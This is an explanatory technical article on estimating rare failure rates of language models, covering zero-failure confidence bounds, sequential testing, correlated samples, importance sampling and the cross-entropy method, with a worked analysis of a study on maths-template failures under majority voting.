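Two models that show no failures in testing may still have very different failure rates. Reichherzer and colleagues compare Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a version fine-tuned to avoid a particular security mistake in code. Running each model 2,000 times typically produces no failures, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on both rates but is not enough to tell whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that the fine-tuning helped.

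If one model fails at a rate of 0.03% and another at 0.003%, there is a 52% chance that neither fails in a test of 2,000 cases, so the test may not show which is more reliable. Giving one model a longer test does not settle the ranking either. With no failures, the upper limit is 19 times lower after 54,218 cases than after 2,800, but only because the test is longer.

Seeing no failures also does little to distinguish between two low failure rates for one model. Kaur considers an evaluator who wants to know whether a model's rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to produce no failures under the higher rate as under the lower one. After such a result, an evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% probability.

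If the first model has no failures, the second needs at least six in equally many independent cases to show a difference at 95% confidence, and at least eight at 99%. If both models had the same low failure rate, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one. All six failures would then come from the same model about 3% of the time, whereas with five failures this would happen about 6% of the time.

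When one condition has a single failure instead of none, the other needs more failures for the difference to be statistically significant. *PresenceBench* found 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 in 72 under another. Despite the sixfold difference, the p-value was 0.116, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten if the instructions made no difference.

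### When to stop sampling

Haldane introduced inverse binomial sampling in 1945. Sampling continues until a set number of failures has occurred, which fixes the relative precision in advance. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross later gave a stopping rule for scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's partial marks.

In Huber's version, the tester assigns each case a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and adds up the times until the r-th failure. If the total is T, then μT follows a gamma distribution that depends only on r. The estimate (r − 1)/T therefore has an RSE of exactly 1/√(r − 2), whatever the failure rate is.

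Stopping when the interval looks good enough has no such guarantee. Suppose a developer recalculates the exact 95% upper limit after every case and releases the model once the limit falls below 0.1%. The model passes after about 3,000 cases with no failures, about 4,740 with one, or about 6,300 with two. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points and another chance at each later one. Its total chance of having passed reaches 13% by about 10,500 cases, and it is certain to pass eventually if testing continues indefinitely.

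The problem comes from continuing to test after a failure. A developer who abandons the claim at the first failure can stop at any time and use the rule of three, because a model with a failure rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. A developer can also plan a fixed number of looks at the data and split the 5% risk equally among them. With six looks, each carries a 0.83% risk, and passing without a failure takes about 4,800 cases instead of 3,000.

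A tester who wants to be free to stop at any point needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true rate. One simple version includes a rate if the observed results are more than a twentieth as likely under that rate as they are on average over all rates from 0 to 1. After n cases without a failure, its upper limit is about ln(20(n + 1))/n. This is 0.39% after 2,800 cases, compared with 0.11% if the tester had fixed the number of cases in advance. Other versions can give tighter limits at low rates.

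### Repeated outputs from the same prompt

All these bounds assume independent cases. For a test with 280 prompts, 10 outputs from each and no failures, the 95% upper limit would be 3/2,800, or 0.11%, if the outputs were independent. If each prompt either always caused a failure or never did, the 9 repeats of each prompt would add no information, and the limit would be 3/280, or 1.07%.

Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation ρ between outputs from the same prompt. Kaur gives the standard correction for m outputs per prompt, which divides the number of outputs by

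1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 2,800 outputs count as about 1,470 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.20%. This is only a rough guide, and Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the exact interval. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from prompt to prompt, accounts for the correlation directly and gives a bound of 0.15% here.

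A test with no failures provides no information about ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from another test or assume a value. The limit of 1.07% doesn't require a value for ρ, because the first outputs from the 280 prompts are 280 independent cases, provided that the tester drew the prompts independently.

Failures and cases have to be counted in the same unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, so they would care about the share of responses that are harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not include the number that were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted among the 4, that number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.22% of responses.

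Different prompts can also be related, for instance when several questions refer to the same passage. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with groups of related questions and found that the usual correction to the standard error still gave poor coverage in small tests. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by using the same 2,800 inferences to sample one output from each of 2,800 independently drawn prompts. If no output fails, the result supports the 0.11% limit without any assumption about ρ.

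## How importance sampling narrows the bounds, and what limits the gain

With importance sampling, a tester draws cases from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weights them to correct the estimate. This uses fewer inferences on successes. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities to work on nuclear shielding in 1950. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but warns that it can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

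### The estimator

Let Q be the proposal distribution, the one the tester actually draws from. The importance weight of a case is w(Z) = P(Z)/Q(Z), so a failure on an input that Q makes 50 times as common counts as a fiftieth of a failure. With n cases drawn from Q, the estimate is

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ w(Zᵢ) · f(Zᵢ).

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is μ, because Q cancels:

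E[w(Z) · f(Z)] = Σ Q(Z) · (P(Z)/Q(Z)) · Pr(f(Z) = 1)
= Σ P(Z) · Pr(f(Z) = 1) = μ.

The cancellation requires Q(Z) > 0 wherever P(Z) · Pr(f(Z) = 1) > 0, which is the support condition. If Q can never produce some of the failing inputs, the estimate omits them and converges to a value that is too low. Q can leave out inputs on which the model never fails, because they add zero to the estimate. Angell and colleagues use a stricter condition, that the proposal can produce every output the tested model can, which is sensible when nobody knows in advance which outputs will be failures.

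Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, and the tester knows of a region that contains 1% of the inputs and 90% of the failures. The model then fails on 9% of inputs inside the region and about 0.01% of inputs outside it. The tester takes half the draws from inside the region and half from outside, following P within each part. The weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 inside and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 outside.

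In 10,000 draws, the tester can expect 450 failures inside the region, which add 450 × 0.02 = 9 to the weighted count, and about half a failure outside it, which adds 1. Dividing the total of 10 by 10,000 recovers the failure rate of 0.1%. Uniform sampling would have found about 10 failures, with an RSE of 32%.

The new RSE is 15%, which is a clear improvement but still well above the 5% that 450 failures would give under uniform sampling. A failure outside the region (a scattered failure) counts as much as 99 failures inside it, and about 60% of such tests find no scattered failures.

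### The ideal proposal contains the answer

The estimate would be the same in every test if every draw were a failure and every failure had the same weight. For cases that either fail or succeed with certainty, the proposal that achieves this is

Q*(Z) = P(Z) · f(Z)/μ,

which is P restricted to the failures. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains, Q* multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor, 1/μ, and is out of reach because its formula contains the unknown μ. A tester could draw from Q* by sampling from P and discarding the successes. But at a rate of 0.1% each remaining case would cost 1,000 inferences on average, and its weight would be μ itself, the number the tester is trying to find.

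Practical proposals approximate Q*, and the best approximation depends on what the tester can control. Kim and colleagues aim for a proposal proportional to P(Z) · Pr(f(Z) = 1). This minimises the variance if each input either always fails or never does. When failure is partly a matter of chance and the proposal controls only the inputs, the variance depends on the sum of P(Z)² · Pr(f(Z) = 1)/Q(Z), which is smallest when

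Q(Z) is proportional to P(Z) · √Pr(f(Z) = 1).

The same rule applies to groups of inputs if the tester can't tell which inputs within a group will fail. In the example, the failure rate is about 890 times as high inside the region as outside. The square root of 890 is about 30, so the tester should make each input in the region only 30 times as likely, relative to the others, as it is under P. This puts 23% of the draws inside the region, although the region holds 90% of the failures.

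### Where the variance comes from

The failure rate under Q, written r, is 4.5% when half the draws are inside the region. χ² measures how much Q changes the mix of failures. It is the variance, over failures drawn from Q, of each kind of failure's share of all failures under P divided by its share under Q. This ratio averages 1. If Q makes every failure more common by the same factor, χ² is zero.

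The weight of a failure is μ/r times this ratio, and the mean of the squared ratio is 1 + χ². The mean square of one draw's contribution is therefore

r · (μ/r)² · (1 + χ²) = μ² · (1 + χ²)/r.

Subtracting μ² and dividing by n gives

variance of the estimate = (μ²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls the two terms event scarcity and weight dispersion. Scarcity falls as failures become more common under Q, while dispersion grows as Q oversamples some failures more than others. Dividing the bracket by n and taking the square root gives the RSE. The bracket is a χ² divergence between the distribution of failures under P and the full proposal Q. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that this kind of divergence governs how many draws are necessary and how many are sufficient.

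| Draws inside the region | Failure rate under Q | Scarcity | Dispersion | Efficiency gain | Inferences for an RSE of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform sampling) | 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 1 | 99,900 |
| 23% (best split) | 2.1% | 47 | 120 | 6.0 | 16,700 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 21 | 194 | 4.6 | 21,500 |
| 90% | 8.1% | 11 | 988 | 1.0 | 99,900 |
| 99% | 8.9% | 10 | 9,898 | 0.1 | 991,000 |

The best split gives a more precise estimate than the even split, though it finds fewer than half as many failures. Putting 90% of the draws where 90% of the failures are finds 81 times as many failures as uniform sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. If 99% of the draws go there, the tester needs ten times as many inferences as with uniform sampling to get the same precision.

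### The efficiency gain

For uniform sampling, r = μ and χ² = 0, so the bracket is (1 − μ)/μ. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two brackets:

gain = [(1 − μ)/μ] / [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r] ≈ (r/μ)/(1 + χ²) when μ and r are small.

The numerator, r/μ, is how many times more common failures have become, and the denominator is the penalty for amplifying them unevenly. With an even split, failures are 45 times as common and the penalty is 9.7, which leaves a gain of 4.6. (These gains leave out the cost of a pilot to find the region.)

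The width of a confidence interval falls as 1/√n under both uniform and importance sampling, where n is the number of inferences. Importance sampling divides the width by the square root of the gain. On a log-log plot of width against n, its line is therefore lower than the line for uniform sampling but has the same slope of −1/2.

| Inferences | 99% width, uniform | 99% width, even split | 99% width, best split |
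|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,628 per million | 755 | 665 |
| 100,000 | 515 | 239 | 210 |
| 1,000,000 | 163 | 76 | 67 |

Kim and colleagues report that the narrowest bounds they could reach shrink much faster than 1/√n as the budget grows. Their curve combines the best results from pilots of many sizes, so the proposal can improve as the budget increases. With any single proposal, the width of the bounds shrinks as 1/√n once the sample is large.

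### Scattered failures set the ceiling

Imagine that the tester already knows the failure rate inside the region exactly and can spend every inference outside it. The scattered failures still occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁴, and the tester has no idea where they are, so the only way to measure them is uniform sampling. An RSE of 10% for the whole rate requires a standard error of 10⁻⁴, which takes

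10⁻⁴/(10⁻⁴)² = 10,000 inferences.

That is a tenth of the original 100,000, so the gain cannot be much above 10. In general, the maximum gain is about 1 divided by the share of failures that are scattered. The best gain here is only 6 because the tester must also use some inferences to measure the region.

| Failures inside the region | Best share of draws there | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 6.0 |
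| 95% | 30% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 50% | 26 |
| 99.9% | 76% | 61 |
| 100% | 100% | 111 |

Shrinking the region further helps less than including more of the failures in it. The smallest region that could hold 90% of the failures contains 0.09% of the inputs, and the model would have to fail on every one of them. Even then, the gain would be at most 8.5. If the original region held 99% of the failures and stayed the same size, the gain would rise to 26.

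The gains that Kim and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit this pattern. On one template, the gain was 1.06 with a majority vote over 4 answers, 2.75 with 8, and 156 with 16. Voting removes occasional slips, which account for much of the scatter among the failures. With 16 answers, the total variation distance between the failures and all variants was 0.983 for one blank in the template. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of values, so at least 98.3% of the failures had values found in at most 1.7% of the variants. On another template, where the model failed on 2.6% of cases and the largest distance for any blank was 0.208, the gain was 1.00.

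### Mixing in the original distribution

A proposal that nearly misses some of the failing inputs gives them enormous weights. To guard against this, Hesterberg recommends a defensive mixture, which takes a share λ of the draws from P and the rest from the chosen proposal Q₀:

Q(Z) = λ · P(Z) + (1 − λ) · Q₀(Z).

The tester weights each case by P(Z)/Q(Z), where Q(Z) is the case's probability under the whole mixture, whichever part produced it. Since Q(Z) is at least λ · P(Z), no weight can exceed 1/λ. The mean square of one draw's contribution is therefore at most μ/λ, and for small μ the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of uniform sampling. With λ = 0.1, even the worst Q₀ multiplies the required number of inferences by at most about ten. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

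The protection sacrifices little precision if Q₀ is good, as Hesterberg shows for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which is 1%. Moving the centre of the distribution to 2.326 divides the variance by about 37. The mixture divides it by about 33 with λ = 0.1 and about 19 with λ = 0.5. However, when the same draws are used to estimate the variable's mean, the shifted distribution multiplies the variance by 1,433, while the mixture with λ = 0.1 raises the mean squared error only about fourfold. A tester who uses one set of draws to measure several kinds of failure faces the same risk, since a proposal that suits one kind may rarely sample another.

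When failures are scattered, the share of draws taken from P, λ, strongly affects the gain. Suppose Q₀ in the two-group example draws only from inside the region, which would violate the support condition on its own. Adding draws from P with λ = 0.1 gives a gain of 0.99, which is no better than uniform sampling. The gain rises to 2.9 at λ = 0.3 and 4.6 at λ = 0.5, and it peaks at λ = 0.78, well above Hesterberg's usual range.

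Kim and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and concluded that it doesn't need careful tuning. Many of their gains do change little, but with 16 votes, the gain on one Gemini template fell from 156 at λ = 0.1 to 85 at 0.3 and 83 at 0.5, while on another it rose from 5.3 to 8.2 and 8.6. A tester who doubts that the region includes nearly all the failures should choose a larger λ.

Two other choices affect precision:

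- **Fix the counts.** Taking exactly λn draws from P, instead of choosing the source at random for each draw, removes one source of variation. In Hesterberg's simulation of a power company's oil stocks, this made the plain weighted estimate of shortage costs 1.3 times as efficient.
- **Leave the weights as they are.** Some testers rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. For small probabilities this lets the weights of the successes, which otherwise have no effect, disturb the estimate. In the normal example with no mixing, rescaling increased the mean squared error about 60-fold, to a level worse than uniform sampling.

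The oil simulation also shows that it helps to cover every way a failure can happen. The company ran short of oil in about 0.3% of simulated winters. A mixture of P and one proposal that made shortages more likely was about 12 times as efficient as uniform sampling for estimating this probability. Hesterberg then replaced the single proposal with seven, one for each combination of the three winter months that could cause a shortage, and kept drawing half the samples from P. The new mixture was 55 times as efficient as uniform sampling.

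*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) studies how to divide draws among a list of proposal distributions when nobody knows which is best. Equal shares give the best worst-case guarantee relative to the best proposal on the list, but they waste draws when the list is long, so the paper optimises the shares instead.

### Whether the cost stops growing as failures get rarer

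With a gain of 6, the number of inferences needed still grows in proportion to 1/μ as failures become rarer. If μ falls to one in a million and the region still has 1% of the inputs and 90% of the failures, the best gain is still about 6, and an RSE of 10% takes 17 million inferences instead of 100 million. Researchers in rare-event simulation have stricter standards. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, defines them for a series of problems in which μ approaches zero.

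An estimator has *bounded relative error* if the standard deviation of one draw's contribution, divided by μ, stays below some fixed number however small μ becomes. The same number of inferences is then enough to reach a given RSE at any failure rate. In the variance formula, this requires r to stay above some fixed positive number and χ² to stay below some fixed number. Uniform sampling does not have bounded relative error because its r equals μ, and so shrinks with the failure rate.

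*Logarithmic efficiency* is slightly weaker. If Y is one draw's contribution, w(Z) · f(Z), the requirement is that

ln E[Y²]/(2 · ln μ) approaches 1 as μ approaches 0.

No estimator can exceed 1, and uniform sampling reaches 1/2. An estimator that meets this standard may still need more inferences as μ falls, but the number grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. If, for example, the bracket in the variance formula grew as the square of ln(1/μ), an RSE of 10% would take about 4,800 inferences at a rate of 10⁻³, 19,000 at 10⁻⁶ and 43,000 at 10⁻⁹. Uniform sampling needs 100,000, 100 million and 100 billion at those rates.

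Estimators that meet the weaker standard exist for problems in queueing and finance, where the mathematical structure shows how failures happen. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, note that these estimators are not easy to construct in practice. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* adds that the classical constructions depend on low-dimensional structure that is hard to find in a language model's outputs.

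Even bounded relative error does not guarantee a reliable confidence interval, because the tester has to estimate the variance from the same draws. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give the example of a machine with two components of each of two types, which fails when both components of either type have failed. Under their proposal distribution, the relative error shrinks to zero as failures get rarer, but the relative fourth moment, which determines how well a tester can estimate the variance, grows without limit. This happens because the proposal gives far too little probability to one unlikely route to failure, and making that route more likely solves the problem.

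### Required sample size and divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, approach the question without using the variance. They ask how many draws it takes for the estimate to be close to μ, in relative terms, with high probability. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the failures as they occur under P and the proposal:

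D = average of ln(Q*(Z)/Q(Z)) over failures drawn from Q*.

The required number of draws is roughly e^D if the logarithm of Q*/Q varies little around its average. With substantially more draws the estimate is accurate, and with substantially fewer it is probably well below μ. For uniform sampling, Q*/Q is 1/μ on every failure, so e^D is 1/μ, which is the average number of draws needed to see one failure.

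For a language model's output, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token. The number of draws required grows exponentially with this total, so small mismatches at each token can greatly increase the number required for long outputs. If each token adds 0.01, failures 500 tokens long require about 150 draws, those of 1,000 tokens about 22,000, and those of 2,000 tokens about 485 million.

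Minimising D does not necessarily give the narrowest interval. In the two-group example, D is smallest when 90% of the draws are inside the region. e^D is then about 22, compared with 1,000 for uniform sampling, but the efficiency gain is exactly 1, so the standard error is the same as under uniform sampling. With 2,000 draws, about 98% of tests contain no scattered failure and give an estimate near 0.09%, which is 10% too low. In the other 2%, a single scattered failure with a weight of 9.9 raises the estimate to nearly 0.6%. Estimates from uniform sampling are usually much further from the truth because they are based on about two failures.

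Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore consider the variance a poor measure of accuracy when a few draws can have very large weights. Their view is reasonable for a rough estimate of the rate, since being 10% too low is better than being off by half. The variance still matters for a confidence bound, because the bound has to allow for failures that the test is unlikely to find.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rough threshold with an exact condition. The estimate converges on the true rate, in relative terms, if and only if w(Z)/(n · μ) tends to zero for failures drawn from Q*. One such failure would add w(Z)/n to the estimate, so n has to be large enough for almost any failure to add only a small fraction of μ. With an even split, a scattered failure adds 1,980/n times the true rate, so the tester needs many more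 than 1,980 draws. With 90% of the draws inside the region, the tester needs many more than 9,900.

Beh and colleagues also prove that an estimate can be imprecise even when sampling finds many failures. With 90% of the draws inside the region, 10,000 draws produce about 810 failures, but the RSE is 32%, compared with 3.5% for the same number of failures under uniform sampling.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also works out a case in which the divergence is low but the variance is infinite. Failure occurs when a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high threshold, and the proposal is the normal distribution with the smallest possible D. As the threshold rises and failures become rarer, e^D approaches about 1.5, whereas for uniform sampling it grows as 1/μ. But this proposal is much narrower than the original distribution. Far above the threshold, its probability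 falls off faster than the original's, so the weights grow without limit and their variance is infinite. The paper notes that the average absolute error can still be moderate in such cases, but an interval calculated from the standard error is not justified. Mixing a share λ of the original distribution into the proposal makes the variance finite, because no weight can then exceed 1/λ.

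## Finding failure-prone inputs with the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that favours failures, but testers rarely know in advance which inputs cause them. With the cross-entropy method, a tester learns the proposal from failures in a pilot. Reuven Rubinstein introduced the method in 1999. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces it to his earlier algorithm for choosing the proposal that minimises the variance of the estimate. Finding that proposal usually takes complicated numerical optimisation. The cross-entropy method instead minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal Q* and the actual one, which is easier because the answer is often a simple formula.

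### The loop

Kim and colleagues apply the method to their GSM8K templates. Their proposal Q has a separate distribution for each blank and fills the blanks independently:

Q(Z) = Q₁(Z₁) · Q₂(Z₂) · … · Q_d(Z_d).

One template asks how much fruit a farmer harvests in a year. It has 81,000 variants, but its six blanks have only 84 possible values between them, so Q consists of 84 probabilities. The tester finds them as follows:

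1. Draw N inputs from the current Q, which is P in the first round, and run the model on each.
2. Keep the inputs on which the model failed. If there are none, leave Q unchanged and start the next round.
3. Give each failure its importance weight, P(Z)/Q(Z).
4. For every value of every blank, divide the total weight of the failures with that value by the total weight of all failures. Call the resulting distribution Q′.
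5. Replace Q with ζ · Q′ + (1 − ζ) · Q, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast Q changes.
6. After the last round, mix in a share λ of P and use the mixture for the importance sampling estimate.

*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) derives the simple formula in step 4 by setting the gradient of the estimated divergence to zero. If 80% of all failures under P have the value 35 in some blank, the best independent proposal puts 35 in that blank 80% of the time.

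### One update by hand

A template might ask for the product of x and y, where x is 15, 25, 35 or 45 and y is a whole number from 41 to 45. Under P, each of the 20 variants has a probability of 0.05.

In the first round, 1,000 draws produce 10 failures. All the weights are 1 because Q is still P. Eight failures have x = 35, so Q′ gives 35 a probability of 0.8. With ζ = 0.1, the new probability is

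0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.305.

Eight failures also have y = 43, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.26. The product 35 × 43 now has a probability of 0.305 × 0.26 = 0.079, and each failure on it has a weight of 0.05/0.079 = 0.63.

| Product | Failures in round 1 | Failures in round 2 | Weight in round 2 | Total weight in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 43 | 7 | 11 | 0.63 | 6.94 |
| 35 × 41 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
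| 15 × 43 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 45 × 42 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| All | 10 | 14 | | 9.74 |

The second round finds 14 failures, 12 of them with x = 35. That is 86% of the failures by plain count, but the weighted share is (6.94 + 0.86)/9.74 = 80%, the same as before. Without the weights, each round would overstate the share of values that the previous round had made more common. The second update raises the probability of x = 35 to 0.355. If the weighted share stays at 80%, the probability reaches about 0.61 after ten rounds.

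The smoothing in step 5 ensures that the pilot can still draw values that have not failed yet. No failure in the first round had x = 25, so Q′ gives 25 a probability of zero. Without smoothing, the pilot would never draw 25 again and would miss any failures there. De Boer and colleagues recommend smoothing for this reason and found values of ζ from 0.4 to 0.9 best in optimisation problems. Kim and colleagues use a much more cautious value of 0.1. Ten updates at 0.1 leave 35% of each blank's original distribution in the proposal, compared with 0.6% at 0.4.

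Filling the blanks independently can waste draws. Suppose a model fails only on 35 × 43 and 15 × 47, equally often. The best independent proposal gives each of the four numbers a probability of one half, so half of its draws are 35 × 47 or 15 × 43, on which the model never fails.

### Learning when failures are very rare

The loop can't shift its sampling toward failures until the pilot finds one. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 10,000 draws produce one failure on average, and 37% of such pilots find none.

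Engineering problems often have a way around this. De Boer and colleagues estimate the probability that the shortest path through a small network with random lengths exceeds 2. Uniform sampling gave an estimate of 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error (RSE) of 3% after 100 million samples. The cross-entropy method gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with the same RSE after five pilot rounds of 1,000 samples and a final run of 100,000, about 950 times fewer samples. The first pilot round didn't need any paths longer than 2, because it used the longest tenth of the paths, those above 0.575. Later rounds raised the threshold in steps until it reached 2.

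This multi-level procedure needs a score that measures how close a success came to being a failure. A single answer to a sum doesn't provide one because it is either right or wrong, and Kim and colleagues learn only from outright failures. Majority voting would provide a score, since a question that gets 6 wrong answers out of 16 is closer to failing than one that gets none. A tester could start with questions that get a few wrong answers, then raise the threshold.

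The multi-level method can also underestimate the probability when there are many blanks. Kroese and colleagues estimated the probability that at least 48 of 80 independent components fail when each fails 10% of the time. The true value is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. With 50,000 pilot draws, the multi-level method typically gave about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated RSE of 30%. That is 63% too low, an error about twice the estimated RSE. When they learned the proposal from samples in which at least 48 components failed, they got 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an RSE of 1%. The maths templates have only five to eight blanks, far too few to cause this problem, but a free-form prompt with hundreds of words could.

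### The design of the main study

Kim and colleagues used nine templates. Based on the listed ranges, eight have between 80,000 and 108,000 variants each, and the juggling template has about 231,000. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (a small mathematics model), gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each inference was a majority vote over K answers, where K was 4, 8 or 16 for Qwen and Gemini and 8, 16 or 24 for gpt-oss.

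Each pilot had ten rounds, with 500 to 100,000 draws per round, and the final estimates used 1,000 to a million samples. The study calculated 99% confidence intervals and drew all the votes from its stored outputs.

### Where the failures were

In three cases, a single value in one blank accounts for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. For gpt-oss, it is the fraction 2/7 in the juggling questions, and for Gemini, it is a field of 35 units in the harvest questions. For Qwen, one value for the cups of water in a ratio of sugar to water accounts for about 86% of failures.

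The models also repeat the same wrong answers. One question gives a 15-to-1 ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups and a combined total of 736, so the answer is 690 teaspoons. Qwen often converts the cups into teaspoons unnecessarily and answers 360. Gemini repeatedly gives 35 × 43 as 1,495 instead of 1,505, and gpt-oss misreads a whale's length of 1,920 feet as 192 feet in five of eight answers.

Names, drinks and places, by contrast, make almost no difference to the failure rate. Kim and colleagues know of no prior reason for this pattern, and a tester relying on intuition would be unlikely to pick 35 × 43 as a hard multiplication. Without a theory of which values are difficult, a tester has to run a pilot to find them.

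Gemini's harvest failures are the most concentrated in the study. At the largest number of votes for which the study gives distances, the total variation distance between the failures and all variants is 0.983 for one blank and 0.889 for another. These are the largest distances possible for blanks with 60 and 9 possible values (59/60 and 8/9), so practically every failure has the same two numbers in those blanks. That pair occurs in only 150 of the 81,000 variants. With 16 votes, the failure rate on the whole template is 0.0953%, so Gemini must fail on about half of those 150.

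Mistakes also repeat in other tests. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) ran a Gemini model three times on each question about a set of videos. A majority vote scored 77.38, below both the best single run (80.22) and an ordinary single call (78.54). When the model got a question wrong, two or three of the runs had usually misread the scene in the same way.

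Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

The failures in these two studies are much more common than those on most of the maths templates, and neither study measures whether a few input values account for most of the failures. The studies are evidence that some mistakes remain after voting, but not that a tester could describe the failing inputs with a handful of probabilities.

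### Why the gain rises with the number of votes

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) models voting as multiplying the error rate by a factor. If the errors in different answers are perfectly correlated, the factor is 1 and voting does not change the error rate. If the errors are independent, the factor shrinks exponentially with the number of answers.

The effect on importance sampling can be large even in a simple example. Suppose that a language model gets 70% of its answers wrong on a hard 0.1% of inputs and 10% wrong on the remaining, ordinary inputs. Suppose also that wrong answers to the same question agree, so a vote fails if more than half of the answers are wrong. The failures on ordinary inputs are then scattered, and the maximum efficiency gain is about 1 divided by the share of all failures that occur on those inputs.

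| Votes | Failure rate from stubborn inputs | Failure rate from ordinary inputs | Share scattered | Maximum gain | Gemini's reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.065% | 0.370% | 85% | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.081% | 0.043% | 35% | 2.9 | 2.75 |
| 16 | 0.093% | 0.0006% | 0.6% | 157 | 156.22 |

The last column shows the gains that Kim and colleagues report for Gemini on the harvest template. Gemini's measured failure rates there were 0.870%, 0.127% and 0.095%, compared with the simple model's totals of 0.435%, 0.124% and 0.093%. Going from 8 to 16 votes reduces the failure rate only slightly, but removes nearly all the scattered failures.

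The close match at 16 votes is partly luck. If ordinary inputs produced wrong answers 12% of the time instead of 10%, the failure rate with 16 votes would still be about 0.095%, but the maximum gain would fall from 157 to 36. A gain above 100 depends on roughly the last 0.5% of failures, which few tests would be large enough to examine.

In practice, wrong answers do not always agree, which helps the vote. In one example from the study, a model had to multiply 19 by 264, and only one of its eight answers was correct. The other seven included six different wrong percentages, so two matching wrong answers were enough to win the vote.

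*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On 500 mathematics problems, for instance, the larger model's match rate rose from 30% to 49%.

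Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems that models answered wrongly more than half the time, from 37% to 14%. The remaining failures are therefore fewer and more repetitive. If this also holds at much lower failure rates, which the experiment did not test, importance sampling should become more useful as models reason more.

Repetitive failures are also hard to notice without an answer key. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning. Althoubi cites the result for a detector that looks for disagreement between samples. It scored 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pilot that used disagreement in place of a judge would thus miss the failures that the cross-entropy method is good at finding.

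### The gains

The study's headline gain is 156.22. With λ = 0.1, the study reports gains for 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes. The median gain is 2.8, which makes an interval 1.7 times narrower for the same number of inferences. Eighteen of the gains are below 2 and only six are above 10. The second largest gain is 17.12.

| Model | Median gain, fewest votes | Median gain, middle | Median gain, most votes |
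|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (4, 8, 16) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (8, 16, 24) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (4, 8, 16) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 8.4 |

More votes usually bring a larger gain, though the trend is weak for gpt-oss. Voting doesn't help when failures are diffuse. On a template about popcorn, for example, Gemini's gain stays between 0.99 and 1.12 for every number of votes.

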